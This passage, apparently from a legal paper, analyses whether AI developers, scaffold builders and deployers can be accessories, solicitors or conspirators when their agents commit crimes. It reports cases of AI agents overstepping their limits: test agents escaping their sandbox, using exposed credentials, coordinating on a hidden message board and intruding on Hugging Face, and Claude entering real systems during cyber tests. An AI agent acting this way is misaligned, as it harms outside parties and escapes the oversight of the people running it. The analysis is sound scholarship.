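Prosecutors can fairly reply that a person need not intend every detail. A user who tells an agent to steal passwords from any company it can get into intends unauthorised access, even if he never learns the companies' names. Where knowledge is enough, prosecutors may also be able to rely on wilful blindness, for instance if a deployer strongly suspects that its agent is breaking into other people's systems and turns off the logs to avoid finding out. Neither argument applies to a user who gave a lawful instruction and suspected nothing.

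### Treating the agent's conduct as the company's

The law already treats much of what a company's employees do as the company's own conduct. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), Mihailis Diamantis argues that courts should extend this treatment to algorithms. The usual justification is that companies control their employees and benefit from their work, and both can be true of software. Diamantis's companion article, *Employed Algorithms*, proposes a test based on this justification, under which a company "employs" an algorithm if it exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable as if the algorithm were a human employee.

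Roman law offers an ugly precedent for attributing acts without granting personhood. It did not recognise slaves as legal persons but, as Mukherjee and Chang explain, it made masters liable for their slaves' business dealings. A master who had ordered a transaction was liable in full. For other dealings connected with a fund he had given the slave to manage, he was liable only up to the fund's value.

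If courts adopted Diamantis's test, a deployer that "employed" an agent would become the principal, and the model developer and scaffold builder could then be accessories to the deployer's wrong. The test might identify more than one employer, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers and charges for each use also has some control over the agent and benefits from it.

The main objection is that attributing an act to a company does not also attribute a state of mind to it. An employee who steals on the company's behalf intends to steal, and the law can treat that intention as the company's. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*, Diamantis recognises that the existing rule defines a company's mental states through those of its employees and therefore does not cover algorithms. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2019), he proposes expanding the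 legal idea of a corporate mind to include the algorithms a company uses. That would be a substantial change in the law, and a court would still have to decide what counts as an algorithm's intention. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), he concedes that most available models for holding one party liable for an algorithm's harms fail his own criteria, which include realistic prospects of adoption.

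Mukherjee and Chang's proposal is a method for tracing the agent's behaviour back to human choices. Despite its name, it does not automatically attribute the agent's conduct to anyone. A court would examine how the agent pursued goals, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and use these as indirect evidence of intent, foresight and care. It would then map the connections between the agent and the people who built, adapted, deployed or used it.

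In their example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches a group of ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of protected material. A copyright owner cannot sue the bots. The user's request was too general to show that he knew about the copying, and he may have had no practical ability to supervise it. The developer can argue that the product has many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang would have the court look for the choices that made copying likely, such as not restricting what the ScraperBots could collect.

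The weakness is that evidence about the agent may not be evidence about a person. A skilfully planned intrusion shows that the agent could plan well, but not that any employee foresaw the intrusion. Mukherjee and Chang can reply that people chose the agent's goals and safeguards, so those features are some evidence about people. This is most convincing for safeguards, because a company that left one out either considered the danger or failed to. But proving that it failed to consider the danger establishes negligence, and the CFAA requires intentional access.

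### Judging the agent by an objective standard

A court could also disregard the agent's state of mind and ask what a reasonable person would have expected. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that the law presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and require the people who design and use the program to take reasonable care.

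Ayres and Balkin begin with the reasons courts consider a person's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for online threats had some awareness of how threatening the messages were. The Court feared that a looser rule would deter lawful speech. An AI program has no political liberty and does not censor itself for fear of prosecution, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

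O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would go further and impose legal duties on the agents themselves, without giving them rights. To infer an agent's state of mind, they suggest that a court might treat information in the agent's prompt as something it knew, or use its instructions and written reasoning as evidence of what it intended. If neither works, the test could be whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. They would mark an agent's offence with an asterisk, as in "deceptive business practice*", to distinguish it from the human offence.

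Gervais and Nay take a similar view of intent in *The Phantom Agent* (2026). According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary, they argue that courts have never been able to look inside a defendant's mind, and instead infer intent from conduct and impute it to corporations, which have no minds.

No federal statute creates starred offences, so nobody can be an accessory to one today, and a court that invented them would go against the rule of lenity. Ayres and Balkin's point about liberty also has a limit. The threat of liability can frighten developers out of useful activity even though it cannot frighten their programs, because the developers would bear the penalties.

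Ayres and Balkin can answer that companies would be liable only if they had behaved unreasonably, much as manufacturers are liable for defective designs. They work out their proposal for defamation and copyright, not for crimes such as hacking. If a legislature extended an objective standard to crime, it would apply only to the principal's state of mind. A prosecutor who accused a developer of aiding the agent would still have to prove the developer's own knowledge or purpose. Developers who were merely careless could therefore not be convicted as accessories, which makes the change less threatening to them but also less useful to prosecutors.

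An awkward result of the objective standard is that a company may escape accessory liability because it gave its agent false information. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation. A reasonable person who believed this might see nothing wrong with attacking the targets, at least until there were strong signs that the targets were real. In that case, the agent would have committed no offence to which Anthropic could be an accessory. If a company deliberately lies to its agent to get an attack carried out, prosecutors can rely on innocent agency. If the company was honestly mistaken, as Anthropic says it was, only its own carelessness remains to be examined.

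A legislature could avoid these difficulties by making the agent a legal person that can commit offences. The Law Commission's paper discusses legal personality for AI systems as a radical possibility. Krook rejects it because punishment would achieve little. If a court punished one copy of an agent, the user could open a new chat, and punishing the whole model would penalise copies that had done nothing. This objection matters less for accessory liability, which requires a principal who committed the wrong but doesn't require that punishing the principal be useful. Still, making agents legal persons so that companies can be their accessories is a roundabout way to regulate companies.

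### The Hugging Face intrusion

A prosecutor would find it hard to prove under any of the four approaches that OpenAI was an accessory to the Hugging Face intrusion, for reasons that differ from one approach to another.

| Approach | Possible principal | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Human wrongdoer | An employee who wanted the break-in | No known evidence that anyone did |
| Innocent agency | Whoever approved the restart on 7 July | That person would need to have intended unauthorised access |
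| Attribution to the company | OpenAI | Existing law has no way to attribute an agent's state of mind |
| Objective standard | The agents | No statute makes their conduct an offence on that basis |

Innocent agency is relevant because OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to hack. But the agents' assigned targets were programs in OpenAI's own exercises, which it was lawful to attack. Saunders had set out to commit murder, so the court could rely on that intention to convict him when the wrong person died. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have had a comparable intention.

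A prosecutor would look for evidence that whoever approved the restart was practically certain the agents would enter other people's systems. The use of exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May is the known warning that comes closest to such evidence, if that person had heard of it.

OpenAI fits Diamantis's test for an employer fairly well, because it ran the agents on its own machines and wanted their test results. Its stronger objection would be that it lost control of the agents once they escaped, but it could still have stopped the runs. It could also object that results obtained by cheating were worthless. That objection is weak, because the test concerns the benefits of using the algorithm generally, not the profit from a particular wrong. If a court accepted this approach and found a way to attribute intent, OpenAI would be the principal. The accessory doctrines would then add little,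 because OpenAI was also the developer and the scaffold builder.

An objective standard would count against the agents, because a reasonable person with their instructions, using other people's credentials on another company's machines, would have known that he lacked permission. But even if the law recognised the agents' conduct as an offence, giving the prosecution a principal, it would probably fail to prove that OpenAI knowingly helped. OpenAI's staff apparently knew nothing of an attack on an outside company while it was happening.

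The answer could change if the roles belonged to separate companies. Suppose a start-up had run the same tests with OpenAI's model and another company's scaffold. If a court attributed the agents' conduct and intent to the start-up, the start-up would be the principal, and OpenAI and the scaffold vendor could be accessories. Any warnings those two had received about these particular tests would then matter.

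The attack on Scott Shambaugh may need no such extension of the law, because a human operator had let the agent publish. Ayres and Balkin would apply ordinary defamation rules to people who publish AI-generated text, and would expect them to take reasonable steps to check it first. If the post was defamatory and a court treated the operator as its publisher, he would be a human principal, and the next question would be what the model's developer knew about him. In the Davos case, there may be no wrong to which the agent's vendor could be an accessory, because agreeing to an expensive sponsorship is not in itself a wrong.

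## Testing for incitement and solicitation

Solicitation may seem to avoid the problem of the missing principal, because it can be committed even if nobody goes on to commit the crime solicited. A company may urge its own AI agent to do something criminal, or the agent may persuade a human to do it.

### A company and its own agent

Under Model Penal Code § 5.02, a person is guilty of solicitation if he commands, encourages or requests another person to engage in specific conduct that would be a crime, and does so with the purpose of promoting or facilitating that crime. The friend who spent weeks urging the burglar to break into the jeweller's shop meets every part of this definition.

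Companies influence agents in three main ways. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, usually written by the scaffold builder, that the model receives before any request. A task instruction tells the agent what to do on a particular run. A training reward is a score that the developer's software gives to the model's behaviour and then uses to adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

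| Element of solicitation | System prompt | Task instruction | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command, encouragement or request | Yes | Yes | Doubtful: it alters the model without asking it for anything |
| Another person | No | No | No |
| Purpose that a crime be committed | Only if the writer wants one | Only if the deployer wants one | Only if the developer rewards crime deliberately |
| Specific criminal conduct | Rarely, because it sets general rules | Sometimes, because it may name a target | Rarely, because it favours whatever scores well |

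The obstacle here is that an AI agent is not a person under the Code, which defines a person as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. The agent's inability to be guilty would not matter, because § 5.04 applies even if the person solicited is "irresponsible" or immune from conviction. For example, an adult who urges a small child to steal can be guilty.

A legislature could easily amend that definition, but prosecutors would still have to prove purpose. OpenAI's staff cannot have had the purpose of promoting the probing that its training sometimes rewarded, because they learned of those rewards only after the Hugging Face intrusion. A manager who pays a bonus for results without asking how his staff achieved them may be careless, but he does not solicit their crimes unless he wants them committed, so comparing the training reward to such a bonus would not help a prosecutor.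 The task instructions would not help either, because they set the agents lawful targets.

Federal law is narrower still, because the general solicitation statute, 18 U.S.C. § 373, covers only felonies that have the use, attempted use or threatened use of physical force as an element. The circumstances must also strongly corroborate the defendant's intent. Breaking into a computer over a network does not normally involve physical force, so even someone who urged a human hacker to attack Hugging Face would probably not violate § 373. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, punishes soliciting computer crimes, but its statute requires the defendant to solicit "another".

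These gaps matter less than they seem to, because a company that wants the crime is usually liable on another basis. Suppose a deployer types an order to break into the jeweller's payroll system, and the agent refuses. He has not solicited a person, but he may well have attempted the break-in. The Code's examples of steps substantial enough for an attempt include soliciting an "innocent agent" to do the criminal act, and giving the same order to software is hard to distinguish from that. If the agent carries out the order, the deployer is the principal. A company that does not want the crime would not be guilty of solicitation even if its agent were human.

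### The English offences

England and Wales abolished the common-law offence of incitement in 2008 and replaced it with three offences under the Serious Crime Act 2007. Each requires an act capable of encouraging or assisting an offence, and again nobody has to go on to commit that offence. The three differ in the state of mind they require.

- **Section 44** applies to someone who intends to encourage or assist the offence. Foreseeing that result is not by itself enough.
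- **Section 45** applies to someone who believes that the offence will be committed and that his act will encourage or assist it.
- **Section 46** applies to someone who believes that at least one of several offences will be committed, without knowing which, and that his act will encourage or assist one or more of them.

A supplier who has heard the whole plan for a burglary and sells the burglar a crowbar only for the money is guilty under section 45, even if the burglary never happens. He is not guilty of solicitation under the Model Penal Code, because he doesn't have the purpose of bringing about the burglary.

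Whether software can be the one encouraged is less clear than in the United States. Sections 44 to 46 refer to encouraging or assisting "the commission of an offence" without mentioning another person. The Act also deals with innocent perpetrators. In the example of the fraudster and the removal man, section 47 allows a court to ask whether the fraudster would have been acting dishonestly had he taken the goods himself, so that his dishonesty makes up for the removal man's lack of it.

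A prosecutor could try the same argument against an executive who knew that an agent would enter other people's computers without permission. But under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 only "a person" can commit the basic hacking offence, and section 47 can supply the state of mind that software lacks without making the software a person. A court would therefore probably hold that nobody can encourage or assist software to commit the offence. The executive might still be guilty of hacking directly, because the 1990 Act covers anyone who "causes a computer to perform any function" in order to gain access that he knows is unauthorised, even if he has no particular computer in mind.

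The English offences are a greater danger to companies whose customers are human criminals. A developer with hundreds of millions of users must believe that some of them will use its model for fraud this week. Read literally, section 46 might make it an offence for the developer to keep its service open. But section 50 gives a defence to anyone who proves that he acted reasonably in the circumstances, taking account of how serious the expected offence was and what he was trying to achieve. A developer that blocks the abusers it finds and serves everyone else should be able to prove this. A developer would have much more trouble if its safety team had reported that a named customer was extorting money from hospitals and its managers kept his account open for the revenue.

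OpenAI's restart of its tests on 7 July would not satisfy any of the three sections on the known facts. A manager who had read the June findings might have suspected that agents would escape again, but suspicion is not enough for sections 45 and 46, which require a belief that an offence will be committed.

### When an agent's words move a person

If an AI agent persuades a person to commit a crime, that person can be the principal. The remaining difficulty is showing that someone at the company had the necessary purpose, since employees rarely write a model's replies or read them before the user does.

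A deployer who tells his agent to find someone to burn down a rival's warehouse is soliciting arson through the agent. Under the Model Penal Code, he is guilty even if the message never reaches anyone, provided he meant it to. Suppose instead that he tells the agent to "deal with the competition", no one involved in deploying it means anything unlawful, and the agent itself decides to ask someone to burn down the warehouse. The person who receives that message may commit arson, but no human has solicited him.

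In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of speech imposes further limits. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. It held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. A chatbot's replies could meet the imminence and likelihood requirements more easily than most speeches, because they may answer an unstable person's own questions minutes before he acts. But the words "directed to" require intent, and a company that did not know about the conversation will normally lack it.

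When a speaker asks for a particular crime instead of advocating lawbreaking in general, prosecutors must prove intent but do not have to meet the imminence requirement. In *United States v. Hansen*, the defendant had taken nearly $2 million from more than 450 noncitizens by falsely promising them that adult adoption would lead to citizenship. A federal statute made it a crime to encourage or induce a noncitizen to live in the country unlawfully, and Hansen argued that this language was broad enough to punish ordinary speech, such as advice to a relative. The Court read the statute as covering only purposeful solicitation and facilitation of specific unlawful acts, and held that speech intended to bring about such an act has no constitutional protection.

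In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a man had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he did not know, and the Court held that recklessness about whether the messages were threatening was enough for a conviction. But it limited that standard to threats. Incitement requires more, the Court said, because it is so close to political advocacy that a lower standard would deter lawful dissent. If a deployer learned that its agent was sending people threats and left it running, then under *Counterman* the Constitution might permit a conviction for recklessness, but a court would still have to decide whether the deployer had made the threats.

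*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is probably the most useful decision for someone suing an AI company. Paladin had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. James Perry bought it and followed many of its directions when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting. A trial judge dismissed the case under *Brandenburg*, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reinstated it, holding that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher that provides detailed instructions for murder with the intent to help murderers. The parties later settled.

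For the purposes of the motion, Paladin had made the unusual concession that it intended criminals to use the book. The court added that a jury could have inferred this intent from the book's contents and marketing. A plaintiff would have to prove an AI company's intent in the same way. The inference would be reasonable against the sellers of WormGPT, who advertised the chatbot to criminals on a hacking forum in 2023. It is much weaker against a company that trains its general-purpose chatbot to refuse requests for help with crimes, even if the refusals sometimes fail. Copyright law's separate rule on inducing infringement belongs with civil aiding and abetting.

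Courts may decide that the First Amendment does not protect chatbot output. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge in an earlier suicide case against the chatbot company Character.AI rejected the company's argument that it does, and let most of the family's claims proceed. Such rulings would remove the constitutional defence, but they would do little to help prosecutors prove solicitation, because the criminal statutes themselves require purpose.

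### Lacey v. OpenAI

Amaurie Lacey died by suicide in June 2025, aged 17. His father, Cedric Lacey, is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and claims, among other things, that they aided and encouraged the suicide. His lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* that ChatGPT made Amaurie psychologically dependent over several weeks and then gave him explicit instructions for killing himself.

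California Penal Code § 401(a) makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to commit suicide. Suicide is not a crime in California, so the encouragement itself is the crime, and liability does not depend on a guilty principal.

Cedric Lacey's civil suit uses the statute indirectly. According to the plaintiffs' petition in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), it is one of four suits that rely on § 401(a) for negligence per se, a rule under which a court may presume that someone who broke a safety law was negligent. Although the claim is for negligence, the plaintiffs must first show a violation of § 401(a), which requires deliberate encouragement.

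The petition attributes the deaths and injuries to deliberate design choices, including a memory that stored intimate details and a tendency to flatter and agree with users. But a company can deliberately make a chatbot affectionate to keep its users without meaning to encourage any of them to die. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court rejected a § 401 claim over a 19-year-old who shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records, because the section requires active and intentional participation in the events leading to the suicide. Cedric Lacey can reply that a record plays the same songs to everyone, whereas ChatGPT was answering his son. That is a good argument about participation, but it does not show that anyone at OpenAI had the required intention. His claims of defective design and failure to warn do not require that intention and look stronger.

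On 3 February 2026 the court coordinated *Lacey* with eleven other cases and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Judge Ethan Schulman is now handling the cases, and MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers on 4 August. He does not appear to have ruled on the § 401(a) claim yet.

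### Florida's criminal inquiry

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. State prosecutors later reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the accused, Phoenix Ikner. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says that Ikner asked ChatGPT for advice on the gun, the ammunition and when the most people would be on campus (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026).

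Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). The announcement relies on a Florida rule that treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as a principal if somebody commits or attempts it. That rule fits the reported facts better than solicitation would, because Ikner asked for information and nobody has said that ChatGPT first proposed the shooting.

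Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, agrees that a person who gave the same answers would be an accomplice. But Sheppard, a criminal defence specialist, thinks that OpenAI's developers could defend themselves with *People v. Lauria* (1967). Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. A California court held that his knowledge did not make him part of their crimes, because he had no stake in them and no intent to further them. The court limited that holding to misdemeanours and indicated that a supplier's knowledge might count for more in a serious felony, so the precedent is a weaker defence in a murder case than Sheppard suggests. Still, Lauria knew about his customers' crimes, and nobody has shown that any OpenAI employee knew what Ikner was planning.

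The investigators' requests suggest they recognise this problem. They subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, and lists of its managers and of staff working on ChatGPT. In September, WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) quoted Uthmeier asking of the company's executives, "How aware were they of the behaviors of the crimes that took place?" He also called for a new law with criminal penalties for companies, which he would have little need for if existing law clearly applied to OpenAI.

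The inquiry appears to remain open, and no charges against OpenAI have been reported. Uthmeier won a full term in November, so a change of attorney general will not end it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a separate civil suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

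*Lacey* and the Florida inquiry both concern a person who read a chatbot's replies and then acted. When an agent acts alone, there is no such person. The Hugging Face agents sent commands to computers and messages to one another, and did not need to persuade anyone. A conviction in Florida would therefore show that a company can be liable for the acts of a person its product advised, but it would not make the company an accessory to a break-in that its agents carried out themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that Florida cited the Hugging Face intrusion in a separate civil case in September, when it asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

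### Findings for the three roles

To convict a model developer of solicitation, prosecutors would need evidence that its staff wanted the crime, such as marketing aimed at criminals. It is not enough that the developer trained the model badly or that the model gave a user dangerous advice. In England, the developer may also be liable if its staff believe that a particular customer will commit an offence with the model's help and unreasonably keep serving that customer.

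**Scaffold builder.** The builder's main risk of liability comes from the system prompt. A builder who writes a prompt telling an agent to recruit people for burglaries has the purpose that solicitation requires, and the agent only delivers the message. Failing to forbid such recruitment in the prompt may be negligent, but it does not encourage anyone to commit burglary.

**Deployer.** The deployer faces the greatest risk of liability of the three, because it chooses the task. It is guilty of solicitation if it uses an agent to ask a human to commit a crime, even if that person refuses. It is not guilty if the agent generates the idea of the crime itself and nobody at the deployer wanted the crime committed. On the known facts, nobody at OpenAI asked a human to break into Hugging Face, so the company did not solicit the intrusion as developer, scaffold builder or deployer.

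## Testing for agreement

Conspiracy requires at least two persons to agree on something unlawful, so it may not avoid the problem of the missing principal, even though, like solicitation, it can be complete before anyone commits the planned crime. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents themselves come closest to having made such an agreement. In other cases, the possible parties are a supplier and its customer, or competitors whose pricing software keeps their prices high.

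### The agents' message board

If 1,200 employees had used a secret noticeboard as OpenAI's agents did, prosecutors would have a promising conspiracy case. The agents swapped methods and files, one of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and many later attacked the same company.

However, the conspiracy provision of the CFAA applies to "whoever" conspires, and the Ninth Circuit read the same word to mean a person when it ruled for Perplexity. Mukherjee and Chang point to 1 U.S.C. § 1, which defines "person" and "whoever" for federal statutes in general. The definition lists individuals, corporations, partnerships and similar bodies, but not software, so the agents could not legally conspire, however closely they coordinated.

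OpenAI could add that all the agents belonged to one company. This is a good defense in antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other, and reasoned that the same is generally true of a company's own officers. But in ordinary criminal cases, federal courts do convict employees of the same company of conspiring with one another, so if Congress made AI agents legal persons, this defense would probably not protect OpenAI from prosecution.

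A better precedent for OpenAI would be *United States v. Stevens* (1990), in which a federal appeals court held that a man could not conspire with a corporation that he alone owned and controlled. Conspiracy law exists partly because several minds working together are more dangerous than one, and Stevens's corporation had no mind but his. Most of the agents on the message board ran on a single research model, so a court would have to decide whether copies of one model count as several minds. Treating them as one mind would be odd, because some were giving orders to others.

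The only known human agreement behind the intrusion is the decision by OpenAI's staff to run and restart the tests. They agreed to have agents attack the company's own exercises, which was lawful. They did not conspire to commit a hacking offence unless two of them also meant the agents to enter other people's systems.

### A human who agrees with a machine

Federal courts require a genuine agreement on both sides. If a would-be burglar plans a job only with an undercover police officer, there is no federal conspiracy, because the officer was pretending to agree. Model Penal Code § 5.03 takes a "unilateral" approach, which considers each defendant separately. The burglar is guilty of conspiracy if he agreed to the crime with the purpose of promoting it, whatever the officer intended. Many states have adopted this approach.

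Section 5.03 doesn't extend to someone who knowingly makes his plans with an AI agent, because it requires him to agree with "another person". That phrase excludes software, as it does for solicitation.

Prosecutors would have a better argument if he mistook the machine for a human. Suppose he hires a hacker on an online forum and the hacker is an AI agent. The Code's rule on attempts depends on the circumstances as he believed them to be, so he may have attempted to conspire. Courts disagree about whether attempted conspiracy is an offence, and a prosecutor would usually do better to charge him with soliciting the hacking or attempting it.

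There is a reasonable case for closing this gap. A man who settles the details of a burglary with software has shown the same criminal purpose as one who settles them with an undercover police officer, and the software, unlike the officer, may carry out its part. But an amendment would reach only people who wanted the crime, so it would not cover a company whose agent produced the plan for the crime by itself.

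### Suppliers who know what a customer is doing

Two companies are both legal persons, and they usually have a written contract. But a contract to supply a model or a scaffold is an agreement to do something lawful, so a prosecutor would have to show that the supplier also joined in the customer's crime. Courts worked out how to distinguish the two in cases about suppliers of sugar, morphine and telephone services.

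In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), dealers had sold sugar, yeast and cans to people who ran illegal stills. The Supreme Court held that the dealers had not joined a conspiracy merely by selling supplies they knew would be used for illegal liquor. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the lower court's decision, thought that a seller had to make the buyer's venture his own to join the conspiracy.

The Court reached the opposite result three years later in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*. A mail-order drug company had for years sold morphine to a doctor in a small South Carolina town, who resold it illegally. The federal narcotics bureau had warned the company that it was supplying such doctors, and that an average doctor needed no more than about 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The company was selling this doctor between 5,000 and 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times that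 amount of morphine, and it encouraged large orders with discounts. The Court thought a jury could infer an agreement from such long and profitable cooperation. It also considered the product important, because morphine, unlike sugar, required an official order form.

In *People v. Lauria*, the case about the telephone answering service, the California court tried to state a general rule. Sheppard recounts that Lauria said he tolerated the prostitutes among his customers as long as they paid their bills. His knowledge was not enough, but the court listed circumstances in which a jury could infer that a supplier intended to further a customer's crime. These circumstances can be applied fairly easily to AI companies.

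| Circumstance | Ordinary AI business | Closer to an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has a stake in the crime | Charges everyone the same rate | Takes a share of the proceeds or charges known fraudsters extra |
| The product has no lawful use | Sells a general-purpose model or scaffold | Sells a scaffold that tries out stolen card numbers in online shops |
| The customer buys far more than a lawful business would need | Usage resembles that of similar firms | A dental practice buys enough calls to ring every pensioner in the state |
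| Illegal users account for much of the supplier's business | Offenders are a tiny fraction of customers | Most revenue comes from accounts that the fraud team has flagged |

A model developer that charges by use earns more the longer a fraudster's agent runs. This alone does not give it a stake in the fraud, because a bank running the same workload would pay the same amount. *Direct Sales* poses a greater risk to a developer that reserves a version without cyber safeguards for approved security firms. Like the drug company, it sells a dangerous, restricted product, though the developer chose the restriction itself. If the police warn it that one of those firms is extorting money from hospitals, and its sales team then offers the firm a volume discount, the developer has done much more than a supplier who merely sells sugar to a bootlegger.

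A scaffold builder faces more risk of liability when it writes software for one client than when it publishes a general framework. Custom work requires the builder to learn what the client wants, and the finished design is evidence of what the builder learned. OpenClaw, the scaffold behind the attack on Scott Shambaugh, is a general framework, more like sugar, an ordinary product with many lawful uses. Nothing suggests that its developers knew the operator.

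The deployer is normally the customer in these examples, and it has usually promised in its contract not to break the law. That promise helps the supplier show that it agreed only to lawful use, but it helps much less if the supplier keeps billing the customer after learning that the customer is ignoring the promise. A deployer that runs agents for its own clients is also a supplier, and a prosecutor can ask the same questions about those clients.

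A contract by itself is weak evidence of an agreement to cause harm. Anthropic and Irregular had a contract and cooperated closely on the cyber tests in which Claude entered real systems, but on Anthropic's account they had agreed to closed tests and both thought the tests were closed. If so, they shared a mistake about an internet connection and did not agree to hack anyone.

### Answering for a partner's other wrongs

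A company that joins a conspiracy may be liable for much more than the crime it planned. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the brothers Walter and Daniel Pinkerton had conspired to evade taxes on liquor. Walter committed a series of tax offences in which Daniel took no direct part, and Daniel was in prison for some of that time. The Supreme Court upheld Daniel's convictions for those offences because Walter had committed them to further the conspiracy and Daniel could reasonably have foreseen them.

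A conspirator can therefore be convicted of the further crimes with a mental state close to negligence. The Model Penal Code and many states reject this result, but it remains federal law.

*Pinkerton* still requires one of the conspirators to commit the further crime. Suppose two companies agree to use an agent to steal a rival's designs, and one of them runs it. An employee of that company then tells the agent to encrypt the rival's files and demand a ransom. The other company may be guilty of extortion if it could have foreseen this. But if the agent demands the ransom on its own initiative, no conspirator has committed extortion unless a court attributes both the demand and the intent behind it to the company running the agent. Without that attribution, the other company may escape liability for extortion even though the victim suffers the same harm.

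Civil law has a more flexible rule. Under § 876(a) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, a person is liable for harm from another's wrong if he commits a wrongful act "in concert with the other or pursuant to a common design with him". The standard example is a street race. In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), two drivers raced on a public road and one hit an oncoming car. The Delaware Supreme Court held both drivers liable, even though the second had stopped without hitting anything.

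The drivers' agreement to drive dangerously was enough for liability, even though neither had agreed to hit anyone. The same reasoning could apply to a developer and a deployer that together launch an agent after both have seen it break out of its sandbox. The wrong would be the companies' own carelessness, so a plaintiff could win without attributing any intention to the agent.

Section 876(a) requires a shared plan for the dangerous conduct itself. A developer does not agree to a customer running a model recklessly just by selling access to it, and Anthropic and Irregular had not agreed to leave the internet connection open. Some courts hold that nobody can conspire to be negligent, so a plaintiff in those states should plead concerted action separately from civil conspiracy. The rest of § 876 covers helping and encouraging, which are treated as civil aiding and abetting.

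### Competitors that share pricing software

Courts have examined agreements made through software most closely in price-fixing cases. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The clearest cases are those in which people agree before they write the software. David Topkins, an executive at a company that sold posters on Amazon, agreed prices with competitors and wrote code to carry out the agreement. He pleaded guilty in 2015.

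An agreement is harder to prove when competitors buy the same product and never discuss prices with one another. In 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave the company confidential data about their rents and occupancy, and that it used the data to recommend rents to all of them. Lawyers picture such an arrangement as a wheel, with the software company as the hub, each landlord's contract as a spoke, and any agreement among the landlords as the rim.

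The spokes alone do not amount to price-fixing. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp explains in *Algorithmic Price Fixing* that a software seller that collects prices and costs from competing firms and sends them back in aggregated form has an agreement with each firm to exchange information. A court must weigh the effects on competition before it can find such an exchange unlawful. If there is also a rim, meaning an agreement among the competing firms themselves, the court can condemn that agreement under the per se rule without weighing its effects, and prosecutors can consider criminal charges.

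RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. *Old Crime, New Code*, a 2026 speech by Glad, the acting head of federal criminal antitrust enforcement, lists the main terms. RealPage may use only rental data at least twelve months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government pursue the landlords. In a separate class action, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay renters a total of over $141 million. No court decided whether there had been a rim of agreement among the landlords, so the case is better evidence of what the government objects to than of what legally counts as agreement by a software company. The government objected to the pooling of rivals' confidential data but let RealPage keep selling software that recommends rents.

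In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (August 2025), the Ninth Circuit did rule on that point. Hotel guests complained that competing hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had all licensed pricing software from Cendyn. After a trial judge dismissed the case, the guests no longer argued on appeal that the hotels had conspired with one another and relied instead on the licences themselves. The court held that the licences were ordinary contracts for a service and did not restrain competition for hotel rooms. The hotels remained free to reject the recommended prices, and the guests did not claim on appeal that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another.

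The two cases suggest that a company does not join a cartel by selling the same pricing tool to competitors, but may come close by feeding each customer's secrets into the others' recommendations. A Seattle judge went further in 2024 and allowed renters to pursue a per se claim against Yardi, another maker of rent software. Glad treats the rim as the deciding issue in these cases.

He also suggests that a language model could be the hub, since most AI providers train on users' inputs by default and competing users may know this. That seems far-fetched for ordinary use of a chatbot. Model developers commonly exclude business customers' data from training unless the customer agrees, and a model trained months later is a poor way to learn a rival's upcoming prices. The theory fits a scaffold builder much better. A vendor whose pricing agents serve five competing hotels from one shared memory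 has recreated the arrangement the government objected to in RealPage.

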